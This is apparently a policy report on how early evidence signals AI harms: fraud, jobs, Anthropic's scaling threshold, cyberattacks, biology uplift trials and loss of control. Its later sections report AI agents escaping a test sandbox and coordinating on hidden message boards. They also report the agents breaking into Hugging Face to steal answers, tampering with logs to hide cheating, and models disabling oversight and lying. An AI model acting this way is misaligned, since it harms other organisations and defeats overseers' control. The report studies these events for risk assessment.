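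Evidence from a lower rung counts as a leading signal only if it has a known link to a particular harm. That link can come from past cases where one preceded the other, or from a mechanism whose steps researchers have tested. Persuasion by AI is a case where the link is missing. In one experiment, people shifted their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, compared with nine points after talking to another person. But a propagandist also has to reach people and hold their attention, and political opinions may be harder to change than guesses about trivia. Bengio and colleagues describe real-world manipulation with AI as documented but not yet widespread, and nobody knows how much more of it to expect when the laboratory figure rises.

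A leading signal must also appear before the harm it warns of. The voice-cloning result in the table came too late to warn of fraud, because criminals had already used cloned voices to steal money, but it helps explain why the fraud works. Evidence does not always arrive in the order of the rungs, and a newspaper may report a harm before any researcher has thought to test for it.

Whether a signal is leading also depends on which harm a government wants to prevent. A fall in the hiring of young programmers is an observed harm to those programmers. It would also be a leading signal of wider job losses if economists could show that such losses tend to follow it.

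### Fakes, fraud and the OECD's incident monitor

AI-generated fakes have already caused documented harm. Company executives have authorised transfers of millions to impostors, and other people have sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative. Laboratory results suggest that such deception is getting easier. In one study, people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes judged its text to be human-written 77% of the time.

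Bengio and colleagues show how the problem has grown with a chart from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database of news reports. The monthly number of events involving AI-generated content has increased greatly since 2021. How well this increase reflects harm depends on how the monitor counts events.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". A small language model discards the AI-related events that do not seem to involve harm or danger, and a larger one sorts the rest. The models then label the individual articles, and the monitor gives the event the most common label. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event is already in the database. This leaves around 10 of about 1,000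 AI-related events a day, although the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30.

The OECD calls an event an "incident" if AI has directly or indirectly led to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. An incident therefore ranks as recorded harm at best, and a hazard can rank much lower. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports.

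In late November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,400 entries. Recent entries classed as hazards included a speech by the Pope about military AI, a bank's forecast of job losses and a researcher's warning of catastrophe by 2027. The total therefore includes people's opinions about the future and shouldn't be read as a count of harms.

Each entry adds one to the monitor's total, regardless of the incident's size. One entry covers the arrest of a man in Australia on suspicion of using AI to make child abuse material, and another covers more than 2,500 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated political content in Brazil's elections. The monitor can also count a trend as an event. For example, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is an entry for a general article about the growth of deepfakes, so using the monitor to measure that growth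 partly means counting articles about it.

Incident counts may also rise because the media report a larger share of incidents. Suppose criminals carry out 10,000 voice-cloning frauds every year, and newspapers report 1% of them in the first year and 3% in the second. The database's yearly count would rise from 100 to 300, even though the amount of fraud stayed the same. The OECD describes its monitor as an automated tracker of "media discourse", and notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

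That share does not measure harm either. If harmful events doubled while AI news as a whole tripled, perhaps because of product launches and stock prices, the share would fall by a third. The same problem affects *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper that sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall only because journalists have become more interested in another theme. The paper is useful for finding out what worries the press, and it may alert officials to a type of harm they had overlooked.

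Changes in the method make comparisons over time harder. In November 2024, the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models for classifying events, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days. Later coverage may appear as a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news for months could count more than once.

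Other databases also depend on the press. The AI Incident Database (2026), which is separate from the OECD's, acknowledged in its February to April roundup that deepfake scams were prominent in its intake because they were prominent in reporting. It also noted that the same type of scam works in many countries but usually impersonates a person or institution that local people trust. A database that expanded its coverage of languages other than English would therefore record more scams even if the number of scams had not changed.

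TIME reported that a researcher named Mylius was working with the AI Incident Database and others on a way to interpret incident data using techniques from disease surveillance. Epidemiologists have long faced a similar problem, because the number of recorded infections depends on how many people get tested. To correct for this in AI incident data, researchers would have to estimate how likely the news is to report each type of harm, and how that likelihood has changed.

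Underreporting distorts the figures in the other direction. People and companies often do not report AI fraud because they are embarrassed, and some victims of abuse do not come forward because they fear further harm. Counts of news stories can therefore exaggerate how fast a harm is growing and still greatly understate how common it is.

Surveys avoid some of this because they ask people directly. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2%, or about 350 people, said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. If the same rate held in a country with 50 million adults, 1.1 million would be victims. The OECD's monitor has fewer than 20,000 entries of every kind from the whole world. Even if the survey overstated the rate tenfold, nearly all of the cases would be missing from the news.

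The 2.2% estimate could well be wrong, though. With so many respondents, random sampling error is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way, but mistaken answers matter more when a survey asks about something rare. If 1% of people who were not victims said "yes" through carelessness or misunderstanding, nearly half of the 2.2% would be false. Some victims may also have said "no" because they don't know that such images of them exist. The survey covers only one moment, so researchers would have to repeat it with the same questions to find out whether the problem is growing. Careless answers would not affect the estimated change much if they stayed about as common.

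Other familiar figures measure exposure or the mix of videos rather than victims. One study found that 15% of British adults had seen pornographic deepfakes. Another estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, a share that would stay the same if the number of videos of every kind doubled.

Harm from a single fake image is fairly easy to attribute to AI, since an AI system made the image, though some abusers might otherwise have edited a photograph by hand. Fraud is harder to attribute because criminals impersonated relatives and executives long before they could clone a voice, and they would have stolen some of the money they now steal with AI even without it. Estimating AI's contribution would require data on total fraud losses and on how often fraudsters succeed with and without AI.

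### Jobs

Governments measure employment far better than they measure fakes. They have long, regular series from large surveys and tax records, so they could detect a fall in the number of jobs without relying on a journalist to notice it. It is harder to work out whether AI caused a change.

Bengio and colleagues cite two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. For the Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations about their use of chatbots and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Their first results, in 2025, ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

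Other studies found that US employment in "exposed" occupations, where AI can do many of the tasks, had fallen for younger workers since ChatGPT's release but held steady or risen for older ones. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and reported in August 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. In Britain, firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

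Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose young people in highly exposed occupations hold 2% of all jobs. If their employment falls by 13%, total employment falls by only about 0.26%, which a national study with a margin of error of 1% would not detect. Growth elsewhere could also offset the loss. Finding no aggregate effect is therefore good evidence against mass unemployment so far, but weak evidence that AI has harmed no particular group.

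It is less certain that AI caused the fall among young workers. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies were already cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing workers within the same firm, since a firm's financial troubles should affect jobs exposed to AI and its other jobs alike. But a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops other hiring, even if it doesn't use AI.

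Another weakness is that the measure of exposure records which tasks AI could do, not whether employers use it for them. Most studies rely on such proxies because data on actual use by occupation are scarce, especially outside the United States. In effect, they use a measure of AI capability to explain real-world outcomes. The Danish study has better evidence of actual use because it surveyed workers about what they used.

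AI's effects are easier to isolate in freelance work, because freelancers have no long contracts and demand for them can change within weeks. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found sharp falls in demand for freelance writing and translation but a 24% rise in demand for machine-learning programming. AI is a likely cause of both changes because they came so suddenly. Employees may later see similar changes, although dismissing staff involves costs and legal duties that ending freelance work does not.

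News reports from late 2026 give larger figures, but they are weaker evidence. On 26 November, the OECD monitor recorded that the German software company SAP was considering at least 10,000 redundancies, about 9% of its staff, as part of a shift towards AI. The monitor classified this as an incident, meaning that harm had occurred, although SAP was still considering the cuts. A company's explanation for redundancies is also poor evidence of their cause, because investors may prefer to hear that the company is adopting AI than that its sales are weak.

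The next day the monitor added a forecast from JP Morgan's wealth management business that AI could displace up to 24 million knowledge workers worldwide over five years. The bank expected most of the losses to come from roles that employers leave unfilled. If that is right, counts of redundancies will miss most of the effect, and governments should track hiring, especially at junior levels. Bengio and colleagues suggest that policymakers monitor AI adoption, the skills employers ask for, and employment and wages in each occupation. Adoption data would be the most valuable addition, because most countries already collect employment and pay data.

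### A threshold that accepts expectations

Officials and companies can set rules that accept more than one kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which can be met by either what is expected or what has been observed.

This threshold is reached if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also reached if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

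Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), and achieving that in one year would take much more than making researchers twice as productive.

The policy also requires evidence, though only weak evidence, that automation contributed to the doubling. It must be "plausible" that automation, rather than factors such as extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of it. Continued progress must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

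*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale and finds that the company's public position changed within about two weeks in autumn 2026. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had already failed to recognise one in time. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of what it had observed from current models.

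The day before, Anthropic had published a document saying, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

The best argument for accepting expectations is that observations arrive late. The prospectus describes much of the company's evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". A model's benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced it, and it takes several models to establish a new trend. If a company released a model every three months and needed three of them to be confident, it would confirm a doubling of the pace nine months late. By then, it would have made as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old rate. This is a practical concern because Anthropic failed to notice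 an earlier acceleration in time.

A rule that relied only on observation could also depend on differences too small to measure. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's private August report, just short of the required two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. It would make little sense for serious precautions to depend on a gap of 0.03 when METR's benchmark analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. There is also outside support for expecting more acceleration, since Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the following year.

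The main argument against such triggers is that outsiders cannot check what a company expects. The prospectus does not identify the future models, say how much acceleration the company expects from them or give a date. METR saw some forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them. METR also reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even people with access can disagree about what it shows.

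The policy's wording makes this worse because it sets neither a time limit nor a minimum probability for an expectation. A company that thinks AI will double the pace of research within ten years could arguably say today that it has met the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences could wait until it felt more certain. Motives are especially hard to judge in a prospectus. Companies can face lawsuits for leaving out a risk, which encourages them to mention everything, but predicting faster progress may also attract some investors.

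False alarms would matter more if the threshold triggered drastic measures. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. An outside reviewer must also examine its risk reports. Most of these measures would be useful even if the acceleration never came, so a fairly low standard of evidence is reasonable.

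The threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but a correct early warning would now lead to less action than under the old policy.

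A trigger that halts development would need better evidence than a company's unpublished expectation. Anthropic could provide some of that evidence without revealing how its research works, by stating how much acceleration it expects, by what date and with what probability. METR or another evaluator could keep the confidential details and compare the forecast with the results on that date.

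## Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as test cases

Signals and harms are especially hard to tell apart for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Cyberattacks cause plenty of recorded damage, but AI's share of it is unclear. For biological weapons, researchers have to rely on test scores and experiments instead of recorded harm. Loss of control could be so severe that waiting to observe it would be too dangerous for any government. Important new evidence on all three has appeared since the 2026 edition came out in February.

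### How much of the harm from cyberattacks is due to AI?

Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but they could not say whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall. Their table of threats shows separately how each type of attack changed between 2024 and 2025, what evidence there is that attackers used AI for it, and how much AI probably contributed to the change.

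| Type of threat | Observed trend | Evidence of AI use | AI's likely contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Confirmed in real operations | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | Sustained high level | Confirmed in real operations | Likely contributed |
| Theft of data and passwords | Increase | Signs that AI can meaningfully help attackers | Limited, probably secondary to other factors |
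| Development of attacks | Increase | Signs that AI can meaningfully help attackers | Contributed, but probably secondary |

The row on theft, for example, cites three increases as evidence of the trend. The volume of data taken by ten major families of ransomware (software that criminals use to extort money by locking or stealing a victim's data) rose 92.7%. Ransomware and other destructive attacks rose 87%, and attempts to steal passwords and other credentials rose 23%.

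The evidence of AI use comes from individual cases. One attacker relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude to write malware. Google found a family of malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running, and a ransomware group used a data-destroying script that an AI model had probably written. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution to the trend was limited, although some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without it.

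That is a fair reading of the evidence. If attacks rose from 1,000 one year to 1,870 the next, AI would have to have made hundreds of the extra attacks possible to be the main cause, and the row lists only three cases. But "limited" partly reflects what investigators can see. Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so the true number of cases is probably much higher.

The trend is also uncertain. Every source in the row is a company, and security companies have a commercial interest in reporting that threats are growing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also account for some of the rise. The 92.7% figure measures growth in the amount of stolen data, which could nearly double without any increase in the number of victims.

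The table's most confident judgement is about phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or money. The edition treats phishing as outside the scope of its section on cyberattacks and includes it only for comparison. For the attacks the section mainly covers, the table supports the weaker conclusion that AI helps some attackers but probably isn't the main reason attacks have increased.

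### What the cyber tests measured

There is more evidence on capabilities. The 2026 edition charts the best AI scores on four cyber benchmarks, which test whether models can trigger known flaws in real software, solve professional-level security puzzles, exploit software automatically and analyse malicious programs. Scores have risen in several of these areas.

Bengio and colleagues warn that such results give only limited insight into real attacks. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a security contest for high-school students but solved none of the problems in a professional one. Many tests also let the model read a program's source code, which real attackers often cannot do, and most measure separate skills rather than a whole attack.

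The edition's best-known cyber result is partly wrong. The executive summary reports that, in one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and the section on cyberattacks adds that this put the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Contestants built systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software.

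The 77% was the combined result of seven systems. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reported at the time that the finalists had found 77% of 70 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54, and an editor's note corrects the number planted from 70 to 63, which raises the share to 86%. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), found 28 vulnerabilities, or at most 44% of the planted ones.

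The ranking does not fit this competition either. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems had to work without human help. The claim about 400 mostly human teams probably comes from a different contest.

This kind of error matters if people use the figure to follow a trend. If a single system found 77% of the flaws in a similar contest the following year, a reader of the 2026 edition would think nothing had changed, even though one system had matched the combined result of seven.

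Even the correct scores are a poor guide to how well the systems find flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that the finalists' scores differed mostly because some systems kept running more reliably than others. One piece of software needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled the systems that finished second and third. The share of flaws found rose from 37% in the 2024 semi-final to 86% in the final, but the organisers had also relaxed the limits on computing infrastructure. The systems' task was to protect software, so the results don't directly show how well AI can attack it.

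In November 2025, an AI developer reported that someone had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a real intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions. If the figure refers to working time, the same team could carry out five to ten times as many intrusions. At 99% it could carry out 100 times as many, so the last few percentage points matter most. But "effort" could also mean the number of commands, in which case people might still have done much of the difficult thinking.

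### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 edition stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real-world cyberattack from start to finish. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in that closely matched this description. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the break-in as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

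Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the cyber skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with some safeguards turned off. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

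People initially believed that only one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In late August, METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

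The incident meets the edition's description of a fully autonomous attack. The models were general-purpose, the target was a real company's live systems, and the agents chose the target, broke in and achieved their goal without human direction. An OpenAI presenter told a security conference in August that fully automated attacks "are real, now". However, people had created unusually favourable conditions by telling the models to look for advanced ways to break into software and by reducing their tendency to refuse.

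The incident fits less well into the edition's risk categories, which place cyberattacks under malicious use. Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the agents were trying to pass a test. The incident was a malfunction that took the form of a cyberattack, and an official who looked for autonomous attacks only from criminals and hostile states would have missed it.

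The edition's statement was correct when written and remained correct for about five months after publication. Its explanation for why such attacks had not happened has held up less well. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems struggled with long sequences of actions because the systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. Agents were still making many mistakes in July. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, but the rest were enough for the agents to gain access.

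An attacker with many agents doesn't need each one to be reliable. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, 700 independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success. These agents' attempts were not independent, because the agents shared what they learned, but sharing probably helped them. A test that measures how often one agent succeeds on its own can therefore greatly underestimate what a large group can do.

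There were earlier warning signs, but most were visible only inside OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety reports that agents in separate tests had been leaving each other messages since May. On 4 July, changes they made to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI withdrew their access and removed their message board, but within days the agents had built another one and continued. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how agents had also used an obscure German wiki in mid-June to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has since acknowledged the wiki incident and is working on a framework for when and how to disclose such events.

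These events were more specific warnings than any benchmark score, because they showed agents already working together to get around their limits. A report based on published evidence could not have included them. Developers don't always know about such incidents themselves. Anthropic checked its records only after the OpenAI incident, and found that its models had broken into three organisations, beginning as early as April. For about three months, nobody had publicly reported an autonomous break-in, although at least one had already happened.

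Attribution worked differently here than in the table of threats. There was no human attacker, so it was easy to say how much of the intrusion was due to AI. But Hugging Face could not tell which model was responsible, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight, until OpenAI's records identified it. If the agents had been running an open-weight model on a criminal's computers, no company would have had such records.

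Bengio and colleagues had correctly warned in the edition that overly aggressive safeguards could hinder legitimate security work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the victim from an attacker. The company had to use an open-weight model instead.

Few ordinary criminals can run hundreds of agents on a leading model, so the incident does not show that they can do the same. But they may soon have access to similar models. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that gap persists, by early 2027 anyone may be able to download a model with roughly the cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol.

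### Why test scores stand in for biological harm

A biological attack that depended on AI would probably be rare but could be catastrophic, so the number of past attacks would be a poor measure of the danger. Researchers can rarely run direct experiments, because studying how well AI helps people make weapons could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Instead, they test models' knowledge or observe how much models help people with similar but harmless work.

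OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, and the best models match or exceed experts on many other tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But making a weapon also requires equipment, materials and practical skill. Experts disagree about how much these barriers would still hold back a novice with access to one of these models.

Uplift studies are meant to answer this more directly. They compare how well people do a task with AI help against a baseline, usually internet access alone. The baseline matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little risk. If 20% of people succeed with the internet alone and 30% with AI, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

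When the 2026 edition came out, such studies had mixed results. Early ones had found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may not have been typical, and the models soon became outdated. A more recent study published by Anthropic found that AI without the relevant safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues wrote that controlled studies and new benchmarks "suggest" AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, and that larger studies were needed to confirm this.

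### Safeguards without proof of danger

AI companies acted without waiting for those larger studies. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's tests had not clearly shown that the model had reached a dangerous level, but the company could not rule out that further testing would. OpenAI took a similar "precautionary approach" with ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

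A very low score on a knowledge test is reassuring, because a model that doesn't know the answers can hardly teach them to a novice. Knowledge is only part of what someone would need, however, so even a very high score does not prove that the model is dangerous. The companies made their decisions because scores were approaching those of experts and so no longer offered reassurance.

This approach makes it hard to know when a safeguard is unnecessary. Scores on the same tests are unlikely to fall again, so a company that waits for reassuring scores will keep its safeguards indefinitely. But filters that block dangerous questions can also block legitimate medical research. Only evidence about what people can actually do with a model could justify relaxing the safeguards.

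The precautions also cover only some of the relevant AI. Many specialised biological AI tools are open to anyone, and a survey of 375 of them found that only 3% had any safeguards. A government that looked only at the precautions on leading chatbots would overestimate how well protected the field is.

### The trial with 153 novices

On 18 February 2026, two weeks after the edition came out, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest uplift trial so far in a physical laboratory. The edition had described a study that was still under way, and this trial is very likely that study, because the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped to fund both.

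The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. The first group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant belonged to.

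The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful, since one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

Other results were more favourable to AI. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. They also tended to get further through the tasks, and led at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

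The researchers chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned result. But it uses much more of the data than the main measure, which depends on nine people. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help.

The trial was too small to support a much stronger conclusion. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

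It also left out much of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. These omissions could skew the results in either direction, since AI might help with some of the missing steps but not others. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### What the trial does to the benchmark signal

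The trial weakens the argument that models with high test scores make novices more dangerous. Participants could use o3, which had outperformed 94% of experts on the virology test, but access to it and other leading models did not make them noticeably more likely to finish.

One likely reason is that experts write the benchmark questions. They know which details matter and use the correct technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. Some of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

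Expert forecasters overestimated how much novices would achieve with AI, as someone relying on benchmarks would. Specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, more than a twofold uplift. In mathematics, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI scores would rise, so it is possible to underestimate a model's abilities and still overestimate their effects.

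The test scores are still somewhat informative. A model that knew nothing about virology could not have given even modest help, and the trial provides little evidence about people who already have training. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or makes experts more efficient. An expert can judge a model's suggestions and ignore the bad ones, so a high score may be a better warning of misuse by experts than by beginners.

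The companies took precautions in 2025 because they could not rule out substantial help. The trial doesn't rule it out either, since its upper estimate is 2.6-fold, so it doesn't show that the precautions were a mistake. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, later assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any model in the trial. According to the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio judged the risk of the model substantially enabling a catastrophe with known types of chemical or biological weapon to be "very low but not negligible". For new types, it judged the risk to be low but was much less certain.

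Repeating the trial with newer models would be the best way to find out whether uplift is growing, but it would be slow and expensive. The original took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, based on their average attendance, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Developers had released better models by then. Uplift trials therefore describe models that are already out of date, though they are closer to harm than benchmarks, which are cheap and quick but only loosely related to it.

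A sensible compromise would be to run a large trial occasionally and use it to interpret the benchmark scores in between. If uplift had risen along with scores by the second trial, governments would have a reason to take further increases in scores seriously, but if only scores had risen, they could give the benchmarks less weight.

### Three conditions for loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, an AI system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them harmfully (a "propensity"), and an environment that gives it the opportunity. They judge that current systems lack the necessary capabilities.

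| Condition | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Planning, deception, self-copying and how long a task agents can complete | Agreement on which combination of abilities would be enough |
| Propensity | Behaviour in laboratory experiments, and a list of known incidents | How often harmful behaviour occurs in ordinary use |
| Deployment environment | Very little | How many AI systems have access to critical systems, and what they have permission to do |

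Capabilities are the easiest to measure, because a tester can set a task and see whether the model completes it. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models on the tasks required to copy themselves to other computers. They did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results on the other steps. Models could not reliably get past the identity checks that cloud computing companies use.

Propensity is harder to measure because it concerns what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. This shows that models can behave this way under pressure, but not how often they would without such an instruction. Measuring propensity is also becoming harder because models are getting better at recognising tests.

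An AI system can have a harmful propensity without being hostile to people. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location rather than to get the coin, and the researchers could not see the difference until they moved the coin.

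METR has compiled the closest thing to a record of propensity outside the laboratory, a list of 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. In these incidents, agents built by leading companies did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results. The list shows that such behaviour happens, but not how common it is. The rate would be about one in 23,000 if the incidents came from a million uses, and about one in 227 million if they came from ten billion. The list also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and documented.

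The environment is the least measured condition, though it may be the easiest for governments to influence. Bengio and colleagues identify three features that matter: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can create new cloud servers has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. The edition gives no figures for how many agents have such access, although companies could count them without a scientific breakthrough.

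### What the July incident adds

In October 2025, the first Key Update noted that evidence of AI systems misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratories. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test but had real consequences for another company, and it provided evidence about all three conditions.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report stated that AI agents could not yet operate by themselves for the long periods that loss of control would require. In July, agents showed greater capability than it had described when they pursued a goal for several days, shared their work and rebuilt their means of communication after OpenAI had removed it.

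The evidence on propensity is also worrying but harder to interpret. Records of the agents' reasoning suggest that some recognised they were going beyond the intended scope of the test and continued anyway. Greenblatt reports that agents also tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look legitimate. However, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and given them a test that rewarded breaking into software, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how the same models would act as ordinary assistants.

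OpenAI had tried to provide a safe environment. The models had no direct internet access until they found a way to get it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Giving an agent few permissions is therefore not enough to make an environment safe, since a capable agent may be able to obtain more.

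The incident still falls well short of the edition's definition of loss of control. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and OpenAI shut down the unreleased model. The damage was limited, and regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. But the agents had been active on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised what was happening.

### Why experts disagree, and why waiting will not settle it

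Some experts think loss of control could lead to human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible. They disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will use them. Loss of control requires conditions in all three areas to be met, so moderate disagreements about each can produce a very large disagreement about the overall probability. If one person gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones are met, and another gives each a 10% chance, their overall probabilities are 12.5% and 0.1%, a 125-fold difference.

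The July incident should narrow the disagreement about capability, because it is now hard to argue that AI agents cannot carry out a complex operation by themselves. It does less to settle the other disagreements. A sceptic can argue that monitoring worked and the damage was small, so people are likely to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A more worried expert can reply that the agents attacked another company a few days after OpenAI had first discovered and dealt with them.

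Waiting for harm to occur would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect no catastrophe for now. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 1% chance of losing control this year and another thinks there is no chance. After a year without a catastrophe, an observer who initially considered them equally likely to be right should still give the worried expert a 49.7% chance of being right, down from 50%. A catastrophe would settle the disagreement, but by definition it would then be extremely difficult or impossible to regain control.

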